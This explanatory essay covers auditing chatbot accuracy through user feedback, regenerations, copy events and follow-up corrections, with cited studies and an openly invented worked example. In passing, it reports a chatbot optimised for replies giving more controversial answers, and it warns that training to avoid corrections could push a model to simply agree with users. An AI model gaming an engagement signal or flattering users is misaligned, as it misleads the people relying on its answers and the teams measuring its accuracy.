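Even a justified complaint may concern only one person's needs. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a language model to classify whether negative feedback from real conversations should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model classified 47.9% of cases this way, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. The remaining cases included a user who asked for a pasta recipe and only later said it should be vegan. Feedback that applies to everyone can still be about style or completeness, so probably less than half of all the negative feedback reported a factual error.

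The researchers then had two models rewrite faulty answers, with and without the feedback. Some of the answers came from real conversations, and the researchers had planted errors in the others. The table shows how often a stronger model judged that the rewrite had dealt with the problem.

| Rewriting model | Planted errors, without feedback | Planted errors, with feedback | Real complaints, without feedback | Real complaints, with feedback |
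|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

Feedback clearly helps models repair answers, but that doesn't prove users' complaints are correct. For the planted errors, a model that knew the error wrote the feedback. For the real complaints, the judge assessed whether the rewrite did what the user wanted. If a user wrongly insisted that 2100 was a leap year, a rewrite that agreed would have counted as a success. The judge also agreed much less with human annotators on real complaints (a kappa of 0.24) than on planted errors (0.81).

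The study also found that LLM judges can fail to recognize a corrected answer, which affects audits that rely on them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases in which only the rewrite with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which rewrite was better without showing it the feedback. For real complaints, it chose the corrected answer in only 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's. For planted errors, the figures were 55% and 81%. Some of the failures were ties, in which the judge still did not prefer the corrected answer to the faulty one.

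Judges seem to do worst on errors they couldn't have fixed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's rewrites, it chose the repaired answer 88% of the time if it had been able to fix the same error unaided, and 72% of the time if it had needed feedback. This supports the earlier warning that an LLM grader may reject complaints from users with knowledge it lacks.

Showing the grader the complaint creates a different problem, because it can change the grader's verdicts without necessarily making them more accurate. Liu and colleagues used a reward model, which scores answers, to compare rewrites based on user feedback with fresh answers to the same prompts. The rewrites scored higher 19% of the time when the model wasn't given the feedback and 48% of the time when it was.

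Experts should therefore grade the sampled answers that users corrected. They can first grade each answer without seeing the correction, then read the correction, check its claims and revise the grade if needed. The team should keep both grades, because the first can be compared with the grades for other answers and the revisions show how many errors only the user had noticed.

### Regenerations

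A log can record how many times a user regenerated an answer, how quickly, and which version they continued from, but not why they did it. The first answer may have been wrong, but it may also have been too long, or the chatbot may have refused or stopped halfway. Someone naming a café may want more suggestions. A careful user may regenerate a correct answer to see whether the chatbot repeats it.

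No published study seems to compare regenerations with expert grades. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) defines a "retry rate", the share of answers that users regenerate at least once, but uses it to measure how engaging a chatbot is. Nam and colleagues suggest that high regeneration rates may be a sign of struggle, but they did not test this.

Designers of search engines and voice assistants have long treated a quickly rephrased request as a sign that the first attempt failed. But while someone who hears the wrong song knows immediately that something went wrong, a chatbot user who reads that 2100 is a leap year may not notice the error. Regenerations are therefore more likely to reveal misunderstood requests and broken output than plausible false statements.

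Regenerations do have the advantage of producing a second answer to compare with the first. If one answer says that 2100 is a leap year and the other says it isn't, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the user's reason for regenerating. A team can look for such contradictions automatically and send them to the experts. It can also regenerate a random sample of answers itself. But comparing answers won't reveal errors that the model repeats every time.

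### Copy events

Copying suggests approval, because people usually copy an answer they plan to use. But a log may miss text that someone selects by hand or retypes, and it rarely records where the text went. A user might paste an answer into a report, or into another chatbot to check it.

An answer that nobody copied isn't necessarily a bad one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a copy event as the product of two yes-or-no variables:

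copied = liked × inclined to act

Suppose users like 80% of answers and copy one in ten of those. They then copy 8% of all answers, but they still like 78% of the answers they don't copy (72 of 92). Copying also varies by task, because people often copy factual answers into documents but rarely copy casual conversation. The researchers' method tries to estimate both whether people like an answer and how likely they are to copy it, but they tested it on copy events simulated from existing preference data, not on real logs. The method also doesn't measure whether the answers people like are true.

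The best evidence on real copying comes from programmers. In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 243 people had 35 minutes to solve coding tasks, either without AI help or with one of several models, used through a chat window or as autocomplete. The software tested their code automatically and logged every copy event. People who used the larger of two CodeLlama chat models finished tasks about 23% faster than those who used the smaller one, but they copied code from 27% of its messages, compared with 29% for the smaller model. That difference could be chance, but copy rates didn't show which model was more useful. The larger model was also slower to reply, which may have put people off.

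How long people kept a suggestion after accepting it was more informative. Programmers accepted 5% of the larger CodeLlama model's autocomplete suggestions and 9% of the smaller one's, but the accepted suggestions from the larger model stayed in the code longer. Mozannar and colleagues compared averages for a handful of models and did not report whether each copied answer was correct. Still, a coding tool that can record whether its code is kept provides better evidence than a chatbot that records only the copy event.

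Some people copy text without reading it properly. Early versions of ChatGPT had a button labelled "Regenerate response". *Academ-AI* (2024), a collection of academic papers with signs of undisclosed AI use, includes 58 whose authors seem to have copied the label along with the answer and published both.

More detailed tracking improves predictions of what people like. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 people as they read chatbot answers. When these data were added, the accuracy of predicting which of two answers a person preferred rose from 55% to 64%, partly because people spend longer on answers they like. The participants asked non-factual questions about topics they didn't know well, so the study provides almost no evidence about whether such signals reveal errors.

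A signal can become less useful once a company trains a model to score well on it. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023), one version of the chatbot BlenderBot wrote 20 candidate answers each time and chose the one most likely to get a reply. Human raters liked its answers no better than the original's, and the share of controversial answers rose from 17% to 24.5%. The study did not measure accuracy. But training a chatbot to receive fewer corrections could cause similar problems, since Huang's results suggest that the easiest way to avoid corrections is to agree with the user.

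### Comparing the signals on one graded sample

To compare the signals fairly, a team needs to test them on the same answers using the same grades. If users correct 4% of answers and regenerate 2%, the 800 unrated answers in the invented audit would include only about 32 corrected answers and 16 regenerated ones. With 32 answers, the margin of error for the share that are wrong would be about 17 percentage points. The team should sample extra answers for each signal and adjust the weights of answers that it could have sampled in more than one way.

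Suppose the team does this and estimates the following results for the month's 1,000,000 answers, of which about 150,000 are wrong.

| Signal | Answers with the signal | Wrong | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | 1,200 | 480 | 40% | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| Follow-up correction | 40,000 | 18,000 | 45% | 12% | 0.55 |
| Regeneration | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25% | 3.3% | 0.51 |
| Not copied | 900,000 | 139,000 | 15.4% | 93% | 0.52 |

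Follow-up corrections are only slightly more precise than thumbs-down clicks, but they flag almost forty times as many errors. An expert would have to read about two answers that users tried to correct to find one wrong answer. Regenerations are less precise, though still better than choosing answers at random.

The last row has by far the highest recall because 90% of answers have the signal. Copied answers are wrong 11% of the time, so copying is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Some of that difference may come from topic, if people mostly copy code and emails and the chatbot is good at those.

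An answer can receive a follow-up correction only if the user replies. In Google's data, about 17% of answers ended the conversation, and the share could be much higher for a chatbot that people use for quick questions. If 30% of the invented chatbot's answers got no reply and were wrong as often as the rest, users would have corrected 17% of the wrong answers they replied to, compared with 12% of all wrong answers. The team should report the 12%, because it also counts the errors that made people leave.

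Corrections are also common enough to reveal a decline in accuracy quickly. Users correct 12% of wrong answers and 2.6% of right ones, so if the error rate rose from 15% to 20%, the correction rate would rise from 4.0% to 4.5%. By the formula used earlier for thumbs ratings, detecting that change would take about 29,000 answers from before it and 29,000 from after, or roughly a day's traffic each. A month of thumbs ratings would detect the same decline only about two-thirds of the time.

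However, a change in the chatbot's manner could also increase pushback, as a decline in accuracy would. In Huang's data, users pushed back against 20.5% of disagreements and 8.2% of agreements. If a new version disagreed with users in 4% of answers where the old one would have agreed, pushback would rise by about half a percentage point (4% × 12.3 points), even if every disagreement were justified. The real effect would probably be smaller, because Huang chose unusually clear disagreements.

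### What each signal adds to the others

Signals often overlap, so their separate results can exaggerate what they are worth together. Suppose 6,000 of the regenerated answers also drew a correction.

| Signals | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction and regeneration | 6,000 | 2,880 | 48.0% |
| Correction only | 34,000 | 15,120 | 44.5% |
| Regeneration only | 14,000 | 2,120 | 15.1% |
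| Neither | 946,000 | 129,880 | 13.7% |

Regenerated answers are wrong 25% of the time, but only 15% of the time if the user didn't also correct them. Most of regeneration's apparent value as a sign of error came from corrections that the company already had. Adding regenerations to corrections would raise the AUC only from 0.547 to 0.548.

With more signals, the table has too many rows, and the analyst can use a logistic model instead:

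log odds of a wrong answer = a + b₁ × corrected + b₂ × regenerated + b₃ × disliked + b₄ × copied + topic effect

The analyst should first fit the model with topic alone, then add the signals one at a time and check whether each one improves predictions on answers left out of the fitting. In the table, the odds ratio for regeneration falls from 1.9 by itself to about 1.1 once the model includes corrections.

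The model estimates the weights from graded answers, whereas some monitoring systems set them by hand. *TRACE* (2026), which looks for dissatisfied users of AI agents, gives a thumbs-down a weight of 1.0 and signs such as rephrased questions a weight of 0.8 or 0.5. Those weights may suit that purpose, but in the invented log a thumbs-down is slightly weaker evidence of an error than a correction.

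A company that already uses an LLM grader should include its verdict in the model, because user signals are most valuable where the grader fails. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of right answers, 20% of wrong answers that users didn't correct, and 37.5% of wrong answers that they did. Among the answers it accepts, about 3% of the uncorrected ones would be wrong, compared with 24% of the corrected ones. Experts could then focus on answers that the grader accepted but a user corrected.

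### Errors that users believe

In this example, about 86% of the wrong answers have no thumbs-down, correction or regeneration. Users noticed and ignored some of these errors, but no user signal can reveal an error that the user believes. The programmer who accepts that 2100 is a leap year has no reason to object or ask for another answer. They may copy the rule into the pension calculator and give the answer a thumbs-up, and the log would look the same as if the answer had been right.

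If users react to errors they believe as they do to right answers, recall depends heavily on how many errors they notice. Suppose they notice 20% of errors and correct half of those. They also object to 2.6% of the errors they haven't noticed, for some mistaken reason, just as they do to right answers:

recall = 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.026 = 12%

Even if users corrected every error they noticed, recall would reach only 22%. Neither better buttons and detectors nor a joint model can raise it further, because all the signals depend on the same user doubting the answer.

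People who trust chatbots more are more likely to accept a wrong answer, and so less likely to leave any sign of the error in the log. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people answered questions with the help of a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when its answer was right and worse when it was wrong.

Warnings may make users slightly more likely to challenge a chatbot's answers. In the second week of Elangovan and colleagues' study, participants could see which answers the language model had flagged. They challenged or corrected 6.2% of the flagged answers, up from 2.4% when the flags were hidden. But the overall increase in scrutiny was not statistically significant across participants, and nearly two-thirds of replies continued the task or changed the subject. The flags also covered problems other than factual errors, such as a chatbot claiming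 to have feelings.

Some users who doubt an answer check it elsewhere and never return to the conversation, so those errors don't show up in the log either. Grading a random sample of answers still finds both kinds. In the example, experts who graded 800 of the answers with no signal would find about 110 errors.
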